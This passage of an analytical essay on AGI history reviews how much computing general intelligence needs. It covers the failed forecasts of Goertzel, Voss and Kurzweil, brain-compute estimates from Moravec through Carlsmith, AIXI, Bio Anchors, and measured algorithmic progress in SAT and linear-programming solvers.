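Goertzel's account of Novamente in the same interview shows that his "conceptual" problems were partly about hardware. The system had three main algorithms, for reasoning with probabilities, evolving small programs, and deciding which pieces of knowledge deserved attention. He said any one of them could produce a thinking machine in principle, but never with a realistic amount of computing, because the computing needed would grow exponentially with the complexity of the problem. The design avoided this by having the algorithms pass parts of a problem to one another. For example, the program-evolving algorithm would help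 the reasoning algorithm discard unpromising lines of inference. So for Goertzel, a good design was largely one that could run on the computers available, and whether those computers were adequate depended on whether this cooperation worked.

### Kurzweil's dates

The inventor Ray Kurzweil was similarly optimistic, but he based his forecasts on hardware trends. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he expected $1,000 to buy the computing power of a human brain by about 2020. He forecast that by 2029 a machine would pass the Turing test, meaning a judge could not tell it from a person in typed conversation. He predicted that the Singularity, when machine intelligence would transform human life beyond recognition, would come in 2045.

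*AGI skepticism*, an encyclopedia entry on the Alignment Forum, describes the objection that exponentially growing computer power does nothing to show how anyone might build an AGI. Kurzweil partly agreed. In *One Half an Argument*, published on Edge, he called adequate hardware "a necessary but not sufficient condition", but gave two reasons to think that software would follow.

One argument was that software was improving exponentially too. Kurzweil estimated that programmers' productivity doubled about every six years. He said three or four of his people could now do in a few months what 25 years earlier had taken a dozen or more people at least a year. If that means 12 person-months instead of 144, productivity had risen twelvefold and doubled every seven years, which is close to his estimate. But he estimated that hardware doubled about every year. At those rates, software productivity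 would grow 32-fold over thirty years and hardware about a billionfold. By his own figures, then, programming was improving much more slowly than hardware, so an estimate of when the hardware would be ready can't be used as an estimate of when AGI would arrive.

His other reason was that the brain could supply the methods. Scanning was improving exponentially, and he thought it conservative to expect detailed models of all the brain's several hundred regions within thirty years. His best example was Lloyd Watts's models of more than a dozen regions involved in hearing. A speech recogniser that used these models as its first stage could pick out one speaker against background noise, which no earlier system had managed.

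This answers the objection in principle, since a sufficiently exact copy of a brain should work even if nobody understands it. Pennachin and Goertzel found the argument reasonably convincing and expected such a copy between about 2030 and 2050. But hearing is one of the better understood parts of the brain, and Goertzel (2007) complained that higher-level thought was "not understood at all". He expected the brain-based route to AGI to take until about 2040 and thought computer scientists could reach AGI much sooner. In a paper from the same year, summarized by CogSci Summaries, he praised Kurzweil for interesting the public in AGI but found him too sure of his predictions.

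Kurzweil's predicted date for machines that can converse has held up better than the main method he expected to produce them. Language models converse fluently, but their makers did not build them by copying the brain region by region. Kurzweil had said that other methods could work, however, and he favoured programs that organise themselves from data, including neural networks.

### What happened to the projects

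The founders of AGI research forecast much earlier dates than Kurzweil did. Voss (2006) said in a December 2005 lecture that no fundamental technology remained to be invented. He was convinced that AGI would arrive in less than ten years, and his company projected three to six. Goertzel gave a talk in 2006 called "Ten Years to a Positive Singularity", and The New Atlantis (2009) reported that in 2009 he told an audience he had seven of those years left.

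| Forecast | Made in | Expected date | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voss, AGI | December 2005 | 2008 to 2011, and before 2016 at the latest | None |
| Goertzel, Singularity | 2006 | 2016 | If people really tried |
| Goertzel, powerful AGI | Early 2007 | 2020 | A concerted effort to fund it |
| Goertzel, AGI from Novamente | Early 2007 | 2012 | Enough funding, and everything going right |
| OpenCog, human-level AGI | 2011 | 2019 to 2021 | None |

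None of these projects reached AGI by its target date. Goertzel had offered 2020 lightly, saying it was "not quite out of a hat" and had a nice ring to it. By October 2007 he was firmer, telling Nason that a Singularity by 2020 should be "patently achievable" if people concentrated on it.

Novamente began in 2001 as a spare-time project and was short of money throughout. The company supported itself through consulting until 2006. According to Goertzel, its customers wanted fairly simple programs for finding patterns or analysing language, and none would pay for a system that could understand itself. In early 2007 the project had three full-time staff and about 40 per cent of the design in place. The system was learning to play fetch in a simulated world, and its builders were testing whether it remembered that a hidden object still existed.

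Goertzel's main claim was that the algorithms would escape combinatorial explosion by helping one another, but the fetch experiment could not support or refute it. As *Advances in Artificial General Intelligence* explains, the team used only the reasoning algorithm and a simple pattern-finder, to study reasoning on its own. They left out the evolving programs and the allocation of attention.

Parts of Novamente went into OpenCog, an open-source project that Goertzel led. It progressed quickly at first, with chatbots, characters in virtual worlds and some work on robots, but then stalled. Its vision program could recognise handwritten digits, but neither this program nor the program-evolving algorithm ever ran on hardware powerful enough for more than toy problems. The language component depended on hand-written rules and was brittle, as such systems usually are. The shared knowledge store,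 which was meant to connect all the components, worked poorly when spread over several machines. In 2019 Linas Vepstas, one of the original developers, compared AGI research to astronomy, where anyone can enjoy a pair of binoculars but important discoveries take something like the Hubble telescope.

In July 2020, the year of his forecast, Goertzel was still expecting the breakthrough. Mind Matters' *Are We on the Cusp of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)?* (2020) reports that he told an interviewer AI was at a turning point and would shift towards AGI over the next few years, and that progress from deep neural networks would stall fairly soon. The shift did come, but deep neural networks produced it. Wang, who has a rival design, writes that language models since ChatGPT have shown "astonishing capability in many domains".

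Voss's company took about five years to get started and then went into automated telephone services. He told Emerj's *Commercial AGI is a Catch 22?* that callers hate reaching a computer and that his would make them "hate it less". A separate firm, Smart Action, began selling the service in 2008, and Voss later founded another AI company, Aigo.ai, according to Lifeboat Foundation's *Peter Voss*. In 2002 he had warned that commercial considerations sometimes take over AGI projects. Answering calls for a business is useful, but it is far from his original target, the general learning ability of an ape or a young child.

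### Whether the machines of 2002 were adequate

Voss claimed that the machines were adequate given the right design. Building an AGI on a PC would have proved this, but his failure to build one does not refute it, because his design may have been wrong.

How strongly the failures suggest that the machines were inadequate depends on how much confidence one had in the designs. Suppose someone in 2002 thought there was a 50 per cent chance that the machines were adequate, and that, if they were, Voss's project and Goertzel's each had a 10 per cent chance of success. Both projects would then fail 81 per cent of the time even on adequate machines, so their failure would lower the probability of adequacy only to 45 per cent. Someone who gave each project a 70 per cent chance would have to lower it to 8 per cent, or else admit to having overrated the designs. These numbers are invented, but the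 founders' confidence was much closer to 70 per cent than to 10.

There is some reason to blame the designs. Computers kept improving after 2002, and a design that only needed more speed should have begun to work as they got faster. OpenCog had another decade of faster machines and still did not produce AGI. This would be stronger evidence if the project could have afforded large machines, or if its developers had finished joining the parts together. Goertzel's 2020 forecast also depended on a concerted effort to fund AGI, which did not happen, at least for designs like his, so its failure is little evidence of what such an effort would have achieved.

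The failures count against the confidence of 2005 to 2007, when Voss said that nothing fundamental remained to be invented and Goertzel told Nason that his team had "got the AGI design right". They don't settle whether a 2002 machine could have run some other design. To find out, someone would have to measure how much computing is needed to run a method that is known to work.

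## How much computing general intelligence needs

The only general intelligence known to work is the human brain, so most estimates of how much computing AGI needs start there. The resource view and the ideas view first clearly differ over this amount. If a mind needs 100 million MIPS, no program could have achieved general intelligence on the machines of the 1970s. But if McCarthy was right that a good program needs only about 1 MIPS, slow hardware doesn't explain why none did.

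### From the retina to the brain

Moravec based his 1998 estimate on the retina because neuroscientists understand it well and robot vision programs do a similar job. The human retina is a sheet half a millimetre thick, containing about 100 million neurons. A million nerve fibres carry its output, each signalling edges or movement in one small patch of the image.

Matching the retina means processing ten images a second, each of a million points. At 100 instructions a point, that takes a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS. Moravec put the brain's volume, 1,500 cubic centimetres, at 100,000 times the retina's. If the rest of the brain does as much computing for its size, matching the whole brain requires 100,000 times as many MIPS, or 100 million (10¹⁴ instructions a second).

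Moravec's estimate of 100 trillion instructions per second works out to 1,000 per second for each of the brain's 100 billion neurons. He conceded that this is probably too few to simulate a neuron, which can fire 1,000 precisely timed pulses per second. He assumed that efficient programs could reproduce what a group of a thousand neurons does without imitating each one.

Moravec used chess to check his figure for the brain. He rated Deep Blue at 3 million MIPS for chess by allowing 16,000 instructions for each position it examined. That rating is one-thirtieth of his figure for the brain. Deep Blue and Kasparov were closely matched, and Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brain's power to chess. But nobody has measured that fraction, and it is also plausible that Kasparov used only about one part in 3,000, which would put the brain at 10 billion MIPS.

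Moravec's 1976 estimate, a million PDP-10s or about 655,000 MIPS, was some 150 times lower than his 1998 estimate because he extrapolated differently from one visual operation to a whole brain. The part he could measure barely changed. A PDP-10, running at 0.655 MIPS, took 160 seconds to process a million-point picture, which comes to 105 instructions per point, almost the same as the 100 he used in 1998.

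In 1976 Moravec used his figure of a thousand operations per picture to estimate that the visual system equaled 1.6 million PDP-10s, or 100,000 after allowing for work that a program could skip. For the whole nervous system, he instead assumed 40 billion neurons, each able to switch between firing and not firing once a millisecond, which gives 40 trillion bits a second. By the same measure, a PDP-10 could produce at most 27 million bits a second, and he thought 10 million was more realistic. The nervous system would therefore equal between 1.5 million and 4 million PDP-10s, which he called about a million.

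In the mid-1980s, Moravec scaled up from the retina to the brain by number of neurons and got 10¹³ operations a second. He later scaled by volume instead, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina, and he recalls that this change produced his final estimate of 10¹⁴. Both methods were reasonable, but their results differed by a factor of ten.

### Sandberg's objections

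Anders Sandberg, a researcher in computational neuroscience, questioned that choice in his comments on the 1998 essay. He pointed out that the retina is highly optimised, repetitive tissue that has to be flat to do its job, whereas the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network and might compute much more for its size.

He also thought Moravec should have compared numbers of neurons instead of volumes. By Sandberg's count, the brain has 10¹¹ to 10¹² neurons, so it equals only 1,000 to 10,000 retinas. He concluded that Moravec's figure might be ten or a hundred times too small, but his arithmetic implies that it was too large. With fewer retinas, the estimate for the brain would fall to between 1 million and 10 million MIPS.

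His second calculation gives a higher number. He grouped the neurons of the cortex into about 10⁸ columns of roughly 100 neurons each, and assumed that each column connects to 1 per cent of the others. That gives 10⁸ × 10⁶ = 10¹⁴ links. If each link carries 100 spikes a second and each spike takes one instruction to handle, the brain needs 10¹⁶ instructions a second, or 10¹⁰ MIPS, which is a hundred times Moravec's figure.

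Moravec gave an evolutionary argument for comparing neural tissue by volume rather than by number of neurons. Two small neurons need as much energy and material as one neuron twice the size, so he expected evolution to maximize computing per unit of volume. He accepted that the retina might be unusual because it has to be thin and transparent. This may have forced evolution to pack in more computing than elsewhere, or it may have prevented the best solutions.

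Moravec rejected counting spikes altogether, because what matters is the final result and not "the fuss in doing it". This is a strong reply, since a brain may use thousands of spikes to work out something that a program gets in a few instructions. It also answers objections about hidden machinery inside the neuron. Another commentator, Paul Hughes, thought that microtubules, the protein tubes that help give cells their shape, might compute as well, which would raise the estimate at least a hundredfold. Moravec answered that he had measured what the retina delivers, so his figure already included whatever the structures inside its cells contributed. The weakness of his method is that nobody can make the same comparison for the parts of the brain that plan or use language, because nobody knows what those circuits compute.

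### Estimates from synapses and energy

Bostrom estimated the brain's computing power by counting signals at synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes a signal to another. He assumed 10¹¹ neurons with 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals a second at each synapse, and 5 bits per signal. The product is 2.5 × 10¹⁷, which he gave as 10¹⁷ operations a second. He regarded this as an upper limit, since many neurons fire together only to make a signal detectable above the noise, and used Moravec's 10¹⁴ as the lower figure.

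Bostrom's lower figure requires less computing but more knowledge. At 10¹⁷, programmers could simulate neurons one by one without knowing what each group does. At 10¹⁴, they would have to replace every group of a thousand neurons with a short program that does the same job, and Bostrom noted that people might work out how to do this only after they had simulated a complete brain neuron by neuron. This trade-off between computing and knowledge is close to what McCarthy had told Moravec.

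He forecast that the best supercomputers would reach 10¹⁴ operations a second between 2004 and 2008, and 10¹⁷ between 2015 and 2024. Supercomputers reached both speeds on time. Foresight Institute's *HEPP*, by J. Storrs Hall, quotes his 2007 figure of more than 10¹⁴ for a $30 million IBM Blue Gene, and the Japanese machine Fugaku reached about 4 × 10¹⁷ in 2020. Speed alone did not make either machine intelligent, and nobody had expected it to.

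The most thorough study is by Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher who consulted more than 30 experts for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) compared four methods. The first counts the brain's signals, as Bostrom did, and the second scales up from a part that machines can already imitate, as Moravec did. The third uses the brain's energy supply, and the fourth, which he covered only briefly, uses the speed at which information moves around the brain.

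The energy method gives an upper limit. Physics sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at body temperature. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can erase at most 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. Carlsmith thought it less than 10 per cent likely that matching the brain would take more than 10²¹ FLOP/s. He found 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s plausible, and thought 10¹⁵ would more likely than not be enough.

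The table also includes Kurzweil's figures, as Carlsmith reports them. In 1999 Kurzweil multiplied 100 trillion connections by 200 calculations a second for each connection. In 2005 he added estimates scaled up from Watts's models of hearing and from a simulated piece of cerebellum, and a much higher one for copying a particular person's mind. The estimates use different units (instructions, calculations and FLOP), but how these are converted matters much less than the differences between the estimates.

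| Estimate | Method | Main figure, operations a second | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1976 | Compared how fast neurons and a PDP-10 change state | 7 × 10¹¹ | None given |
| Moravec, mid-1980s | Scaled up the retina by number of neurons | 10¹³ | None given |
| Moravec, 1998 | Scaled up the retina by volume | 10¹⁴ | None given |
| Sandberg, 1998 | Counted spikes between columns of the cortex | 10¹⁶ | None given |
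| Bostrom, 1998 | Counted signals at synapses | 10¹⁷, as an upper limit | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ |
| Kurzweil, 1999 and 2005 | Counted signals, and scaled up models of brain regions | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁹ |
| Carlsmith, 2020 | Compared four methods | 10¹⁵ | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ |

Carlsmith's plausible range covers a factor of 10,000, which is only about 13 doublings, or twenty years of progress at 18 months a doubling. The uncertainty matters more for judging whether the machines of 2002 were fast enough. The Earth Simulator, a supercomputer used for climate research, ran at 114 million MIPS, slightly above Moravec's figure for a brain, so by his estimate the readiness view was correct about that one machine. By Sandberg's estimate it was about ninety times too slow, and a PC like the one Voss used was millions of times too slow.

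Some people put the requirement below every figure in the table. Hall reported that Minsky kept insisting existing machines were adequate, and Hall assigned him a figure of 10¹¹, the speed of a top PC in 2007.

All the estimates rest on limited neuroscience. The nematode worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. At Moravec's rate of 1,000 instructions per neuron per second, matching its nervous system would take 0.3 MIPS, half the speed of a PDP-10. Yet Carlsmith found that by 2020 nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like a real one in a wide range of situations. Although Moravec's rate applies only to large groups of neurons, and copying a real worm is harder than designing something equally capable, the obstacle was plainly a lack of knowledge rather than computing speed.

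### Why the brain does not show the minimum

Carlsmith noted that the brain can show that a certain amount of computing is enough, given the right software, but not that a machine needs that much. He compared the problem to building a bridge when you know of only one other. If the old bridge contains 100,000 bricks, then 100,000 bricks are enough, but a better engineer might need far fewer.

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky went further in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), arguing that such figures are useless for predicting when AGI will arrive. The essay is a series of imaginary conversations, the first of them with Moravec. Yudkowsky argued that the date depends on how much computing power people have, how much they know about building minds, and how much computing a mind takes at each level of knowledge. He said Moravec had a good graph of only the first.

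Yudkowsky was confident that engineers could eventually build a mind that uses less computing than the brain. Most neurons fire fewer than 200 times a second, so the brain can complete only about a hundred sequential steps in the time it takes to recognise something, and it relies on billions of neurons working in parallel to compensate. A chip can do a billion steps one after another. It can imitate a thousand parallel steps by doing them in turn, but a thousand slow processors often can't imitate a long sequence in which each step depends on the result of the last. Transistors are also more precise than synapses. General intelligence had only recently begun to evolve, so he saw no reason to think the brain had the design that needs the least computing.

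Yudkowsky's best-known argument uses an analogy with energy. The brain uses about 20 watts, but nobody expects AGI to arrive when computers can draw 20 watts, because brains and computers use energy too differently for the comparison to help. Yudkowsky said that they also use computation differently, and that people take comparisons of computation seriously only because they know less about computation than about energy.

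The energy comparison is a good objection to anyone who expects a mind to appear on the day a computer reaches 10¹⁴ operations a second. It is a weaker objection to Moravec's actual argument, because nearly everyone in this dispute thinks a mind consists of operations on information, whereas energy is only needed to run it. Yudkowsky's version of Moravec also predicts strong AI in about 2010, but Moravec himself did not expect affordable hardware until 2020 or 2030.

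The imaginary Moravec replies that if evolution, a blind process, produced intelligence with this much computing, human engineers should not need vastly more. This is a fair point, and it extends the real Moravec's own evolutionary argument. Yudkowsky answered that, if so, supercomputers should already have matched the agility and eyesight of spiders. Their failure to do so was a real problem for the resource view in 2021, though people have put much less work into robots than into chess or language.

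If people fail to build a mind on a machine as powerful as the brain, they can't blame the machine's speed, because the brain shows that a good enough program exists. They could still blame the machine's memory or the difficulty of finding the program. Estimates of the brain's computing power can't settle why attempts failed on the far weaker machines of the 1970s.

### Intelligence with unlimited computing

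AIXI is at the other extreme because its design does not depend on using computing cleverly. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined it in 2000 as a mathematical description of an ideal agent, and he later wrote a chapter on it for the same book as Voss's paper. At each step, AIXI takes an action, then receives an observation and a numerical reward. Its goal is to maximize its total reward.

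To choose an action, AIXI treats every possible computer program as a theory of how its surroundings work. It discards those that conflict with what it has observed. It gives each of the rest a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, where *n* is the program's length in bits, so a program of 10 bits counts eight times as much as one of 13 bits. This weighting is a precise form of the old advice to prefer simple explanations. AIXI then calculates the expected reward of every possible course of action under the weighted mixture and takes the first step of the best one.

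No computer can run AIXI. There are infinitely many programs to consider, and no general method can determine whether a given program will ever finish. Hutter therefore defined a bounded version, AIXI*tl*, which considers only programs of at most *l* bits that take at most *t* steps to choose an action. Each program is a complete decision procedure that outputs an action and an estimate of future reward. AIXI*tl* first searches for proofs that a program never overestimates its reward. It then runs every program with such a proof and takes the action proposed by the one with the highest estimate.

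Hutter proved that AIXI*tl* does at least as well, by his measure, as any program within set limits on length and computing time that provably never overestimates its expected reward. In principle, someone who sets those limits and supplies a suitable reward already has a program for AGI and only needs to make it more efficient. McCarthy was right in 1976 that nobody had brute-force solutions to most AI problems, but Hutter supplied one about 25 years later.

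The drawback is the number of programs. There are about 2ˡ programs of up to *l* bits, so each action takes on the order of *t* × 2ˡ steps, in addition to the search for proofs. If *l* is 1,000 bits (125 characters, or about two lines of typing) and *t* is a million steps, a single action takes about 10³⁰⁷ steps, since 2¹⁰⁰⁰ is about 10³⁰¹.

Faster machines barely help, because doubling the speed adds only one bit to *l*. The table below gives the length of the longest programs that AIXI*tl* could consider when choosing a single action, with *t* still at a million.

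| Computing available for one action | Longest programs, in bits |
|---|---|
| Fugaku for one second | 38 |
| Fugaku, after another millionfold gain in speed | 58 |
| Fugaku, running since the Big Bang | 97 |
| A Fugaku for each of the 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe, running since the Big Bang | 363 |

The thirty years of progress before 2002 amounted to about 20 bits, and even the billionfold gain that McCarthy thought might not be enough amounts to only 30.

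The brain, at perhaps 10¹⁵ operations a second, is less general than AIXI*tl* but good enough to count as intelligent. Better methods have to close nearly all of the gap between 10³⁰⁷ and 10¹⁵, since no conceivable hardware could. This supports the ideas view insofar as some ideas were indispensable. But it doesn't show that researchers lacked them in 1970, or that the ideas they needed would have run on a PDP-10.

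### Producing a mind and running one

The estimates above cover only the computing needed to run a finished mind. Producing one can take far more. Carlsmith gave the example of ResNet-152, an image-recognition network that uses about 10¹⁰ FLOP to classify a picture but took about 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times as much.

People have used biology to make two estimates of how much computation training needs. The lower one treats a human childhood as a training run. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, a brain does about 10²⁴ FLOP in its first thirty years, or nearly a billion seconds. The Earth Simulator was fast enough to run a mind in 2002 but far too slow to train one, because it would have needed almost 900 years to do that much computation.

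The higher estimate adds up the computation in the nervous systems of all the animals that ever lived, on the grounds that evolution had already shaped the newborn brain over hundreds of millions of years. Most of this computation took place in tiny worms, because there have been so many of them.

Ajeya Cotra, a senior researcher at Open Philanthropy, combined both estimates with several others in a 2020 report usually called Bio Anchors. Her draft put the evolutionary total at about 10⁴¹ FLOP, though *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Alexander, 2026) gives it as 10⁴⁵. Her estimates between the extremes were for neural networks about as powerful as a brain, and varied with the length of the tasks the networks had to learn to plan for, from seconds to years. Longer tasks require more computing because a network gets feedback on each attempt only when the task ends.

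She then weighted each estimate and compared the result with how much computing AI companies were likely to be able to buy. According to the summary in *Biological Anchors* (Alexander, 2022), the report gave "transformative AI" (AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did) a 10 per cent chance by 2031, a 50 per cent chance by 2052 and almost 80 per cent by 2100.

Yudkowsky thought that adding the computation needed for training repeated Moravec's mistake. People who invent and train a new kind of program use computation very differently from evolution, so he saw no reason for the totals to be similar. The evidence so far supports him on the evolutionary estimate. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP to train. According to figures Alexander cites from the research group Epoch, the computation used for training has grown 3.6-fold a year.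 Six years at that rate would bring the largest runs to about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, two hundred times the estimate for a human childhood. The evolutionary estimate is still hundreds of trillions of times larger, yet the models can already do a good deal of skilled work.

The childhood estimate has proved much more accurate, but it was still too low for the methods available. By Moravec's lower figure for the brain, training GPT-3 took about as much computing as a person's brain does in thirty years, yet GPT-3 did not have an adult's abilities. One reason may be that children learn from far fewer examples than language models do.

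Cotra tried to allow for machines being less efficient than brains. According to David Schneider-Joseph, a reader whose comment Alexander repeated in *Open Thread 422*, she assumed they were roughly 300 times less efficient, give or take a factor of ten, based partly on how dialysis machines compare with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Schneider-Joseph objected that these comparisons would have produced much the same figure twenty years earlier or later. That is a serious fault in an estimate of what machine learning could do specifically in 2020, and Alexander asked whether everyone had missed it.

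In 2022 Cotra moved her median date to 2040. Alexander attributes the original error mostly to her estimate of how fast better algorithms would reduce the cost of training, the input she had said she studied least. John Crox put Epoch's measured rates into Tom Davidson's later version of the model and got 2030. Cotra now works at METR, an organisation that tests AI models. AI Productivity's *AI Forecaster Ajeya Cotra Says Agent Capabilities Are Doubling Every 3.5 Months* reports that in early 2026 she revised predictions she had made a month earlier, because she had underestimated how fast AI agents were improving at software engineering.

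Alexander considers the method a partial success because correcting one or two inputs gives a date that now looks reasonable. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, points out that the forecasters behind the later AI 2027 scenario replaced the biological estimates of how much computing AGI needs with their own. It calls estimating that quantity the hard part. The reply is right that this weakens the case for using biology. Cotra's lasting contribution was to treat training as the main computing requirement, an approach that does not depend on biological comparisons.

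### Moravec's forecast in December 2026

Language models offer a check on the estimates that does not depend on the brain. A model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it performs about 2 FLOP (one multiplication and one addition) per active parameter, meaning one it uses for that token.

The leading companies do not publish the sizes of their models, so 100 billion active parameters is an assumption for a large one in December 2026. Such a model does 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, and at 50 tokens a second, much faster than anyone can talk, it needs 10¹³ FLOP/s. By Nordhaus's conversion that is 32 million MIPS, about a third of Moravec's figure for the brain. A model ten times larger would need about three times Moravec's figure. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024 whose size is public, has 37 billion active parameters and would need an eighth of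 Moravec's figure. Long documents require more computing, because the model also has to relate each new token to the earlier ones.

These models write, program and answer questions across most subjects, but a human brain also sees, keeps its balance and controls two hands, so the comparison is imperfect. It still suggests that Moravec's figure was about right. A wide range of intellectual work has turned out not to need very detailed simulation of neurons, which would take 10¹⁸ operations a second or more.

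Moravec forecast that 100 million MIPS would "arrive in home computers before 2030", for about $1,000. His best machine of 1997 gave 119 MIPS at that price, so the forecast required an 840,000-fold gain, or one doubling every 20 months for 33 years. The forecast was cautious, since he believed speeds were then doubling every 12 months.

Moravec's forecast came true early for arithmetic speed. Hall noted that by 2009 graphics cards gave about 2 trillion FLOP/s for $500, so 10¹⁴ FLOP/s would have cost $25,000. According to Carlsmith, a single processor of about that speed, Nvidia's V100, cost just under $9,000 in 2020. In January 2025 Nvidia launched the RTX 5090, a card for home computers rated at about 105 trillion FLOP/s, at a list price of $1,999, or roughly $1,000 in 1997 dollars. That is 10¹⁴ instructions a second even if each FLOP counts as only one instruction. The rest of the computer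 costs extra, and shops often charged more than the list price, but Moravec's deadline was still five years away.

Home computers are far behind in general-purpose speed, which is what he measured in 1997. A good desktop processor with 16 cores, each doing four instructions per tick of a 5-gigahertz clock, reaches 320,000 MIPS, which is about 300 times too slow. A graphics card gets its speed by doing the same operation on thousands of numbers at once, which is little help to a symbolic program.

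Moravec's prediction about memory was also wrong. He estimated that the brain's 100 trillion synapses store about a byte each, or 100 million megabytes in total, and he expected computers to go on having about one megabyte for each MIPS, as they always had. The RTX 5090 has 32,000 megabytes, about 3,000 times less than his estimate for the brain. It is fast enough to run the 100-billion-parameter model but doesn't have enough memory to hold it, since the model takes up 100,000 megabytes at one byte per parameter.

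One of the commentators in 1998, the engineer Dan Clemmensen, suggested that special-purpose circuits might bring human-level hardware sooner than ordinary processors would. Moravec agreed that such circuits sometimes helped, citing the graphics hardware then appearing in PCs, but thought that "even there the advantage may be fleeting".

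## How much programs improved by themselves

The case for taking up AGI again rests on better programs as well as faster machines. Programs improved partly because they ran on faster hardware and partly because of better methods, known as algorithmic progress. People can measure algorithmic progress only where programs have a clear score, so most of the evidence comes from logic puzzles, planning problems and games.

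Researchers measure software gains most directly by running old and new programs on both an old and a new machine. Running the old programs on the new machine shows the gain from hardware alone, and running the new programs on the old machine shows the gain from better methods alone.

### Logic problems

The most complete swap test is *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* by Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020). SAT is short for satisfiability. A SAT solver takes a formula built from statements that can each be true or false, and determines whether some choice of these values makes the whole formula true. A hundred statements allow about 10³⁰ combinations, so SAT is a pure example of the combinatorial explosion.

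The old machine had a 467 MHz Pentium III from 1999, and the new one, from 2019, had Intel Xeon processors. The test compared three programs from 1996 to 2003 with three from 2016 to 2019. Each program had 15 minutes and 512 MB of memory for each of 200 problems.

| Problems solved, out of 200 | 1999 machine | 2019 machine |
|---|---|---|
| Old programs, average | 53 | 80 |
| New programs, average | 94 | 191 |
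| Old programs, solved by at least one of the three | 87 | 124 |
| New programs, solved by at least one of the three | 124 | 198 |

The new programs solved an average of 94 problems on the old machine, compared with 80 for the old programs on the new machine. Counting every problem solved by at least one program, each group of three solved 124.

The new machine alone raised the average number of problems solved by 27 and the new programs alone raised it by 41, but together they raised it by 138. About half of the improvement therefore needed both the new machine and the new programs. One reason may be that programmers write for the machines they have. MapleSat19, which won the 2019 SAT competition, solved 195 problems on the new machine but only 77 on the old one, where both of the other new programs solved more. Fichte and colleagues suspect that its designers had tuned it closely to modern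 hardware.

The test probably understates what better methods contributed, because the old team already had the most important one. Until the late 1990s, most SAT programs made a guess, followed its consequences, and backed up when they hit a contradiction. Newer programs also work out which guesses caused the contradiction and add a rule to avoid repeating that combination. The test also included versions of both methods that the computer scientist Donald Knuth wrote without hardware tricks. How much a faster machine helps depends heavily on the program it runs. The older method solved six problems on the 1999 machine and four on the 2019 machine, while the newer method solved 31 and 98. But when the older method first simplified each formula, it went from four problems to 45, more than the newer method solved on the old machine.

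### Planning problems

Linear programming finds the best way to divide limited resources when all the costs and limits are simple sums. An early problem was finding the cheapest diet that meets a person's nutritional needs. Solving it for 77 foods and nine requirements took 120 person-days on desk calculators in 1947, according to *Solving Linear and Integer Programs* (Grötschel, 2014). Airlines and factories now solve linear programs with millions of variables.

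Martin Grötschel, a German mathematician, also supplied the most quoted figure for algorithmic progress. It appears in *Designing a Digital Future*, a 2010 report by the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. A production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 took about a minute in 2003. As the blog post *Big problems with big iron* (2011) explains, the total speed-up is the product of two factors:

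43 million ≈ 1,000 (faster processors) × 43,000 (better algorithms).

Nobody ran the 82-year calculation. The figures match an experiment in Bixby (2015), *Computational Progress in Linear and Mixed Integer Programming*. Robert Bixby ran successive versions of CPLEX, a commercial program, on one 2 GHz Pentium 4. The 1988 version took 29.8 days, the 1997 version 1.5 hours and the 2003 version 59.1 seconds, a 43,500-fold speed-up from 1988 to 2003. Multiplying 29.8 days by 1,000 to account for the slower machines of 1988 gives 82 years. The software factor was therefore measured, but the hardware factor looks like a round estimate, equal to one doubling every 18 months.

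The winning program still used the simplex algorithm, which George Dantzig invented in 1947. The 43,500-fold gain therefore came from decades of work on carrying out the same basic idea more efficiently. This kind of progress fits neither the resource view nor the ideas view very well.

It is also an unusually favorable example. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) describes it as "very likely chosen to exhibit large speedups". An earlier study by Bixby, covering many linear programs, found that machines and algorithms each made solving them about 1,000 times faster between 1987 and 2001. Bixby founded CPLEX and later its rival, Gurobi. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) points out that the head of a company selling linear programming software has a reason to show large gains.

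Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022), in *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*, provide a broader check, though one of them also works for a company that sells a solver. They ran an unchanged program on an old Pentium III and on a modern desktop, and found that hardware had become about 20 times faster for this work. They then compared old and new programs on the modern machine. For linear programming, the new ones were nine times faster, which made the total speedup about 180-fold. Progress was far slower than before 2003, and Bixby agrees that linear programming had improved little since 2004.

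Integer programming, which requires some answers to be whole numbers, progressed faster. An airline, for example, can't send half an aircraft. Grötschel says such problems were "impossible" to solve in practice in the 1970s. Between 2001 and 2020 the programs themselves became about 50 times faster, and faster hardware brought the total gain to 1,000 times.

Even that figure leaves out the most important change, because it covers only problems that the old programs could solve within a day. In one standard collection of 240 problems, there were 149 that no old program could solve, even on the modern machine. The new programs solved those in 104 seconds on average. Koch and colleagues declined to turn this into a single speed-up factor, because the result depends on how long the old programs are allowed to run and how heavily failures are penalised. Different choices gave factors from 37 to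 8,125.

Faster hardware would have helped the old programs little. Only 14 problems in the whole study took them between 2 and 24 hours, so a machine twelve times faster would have let them solve only 14 more within a two-hour limit. In this field, at least, better methods solved problems that the old programs could not solve even on faster hardware.

Many of those methods were old. In 1957 the mathematician Ralph Gomory published a way to add constraints that rule out fractional answers, and others developed the theory through the 1970s and 1980s. According to Bixby, commercial programs made little use of this work until 1998, when CPLEX implemented the backlog of methods and had its largest single jump in speed. One likely reason for the delay is that each added constraint creates another linear program to solve, so the technique helps only when linear programming is fast and reliable.

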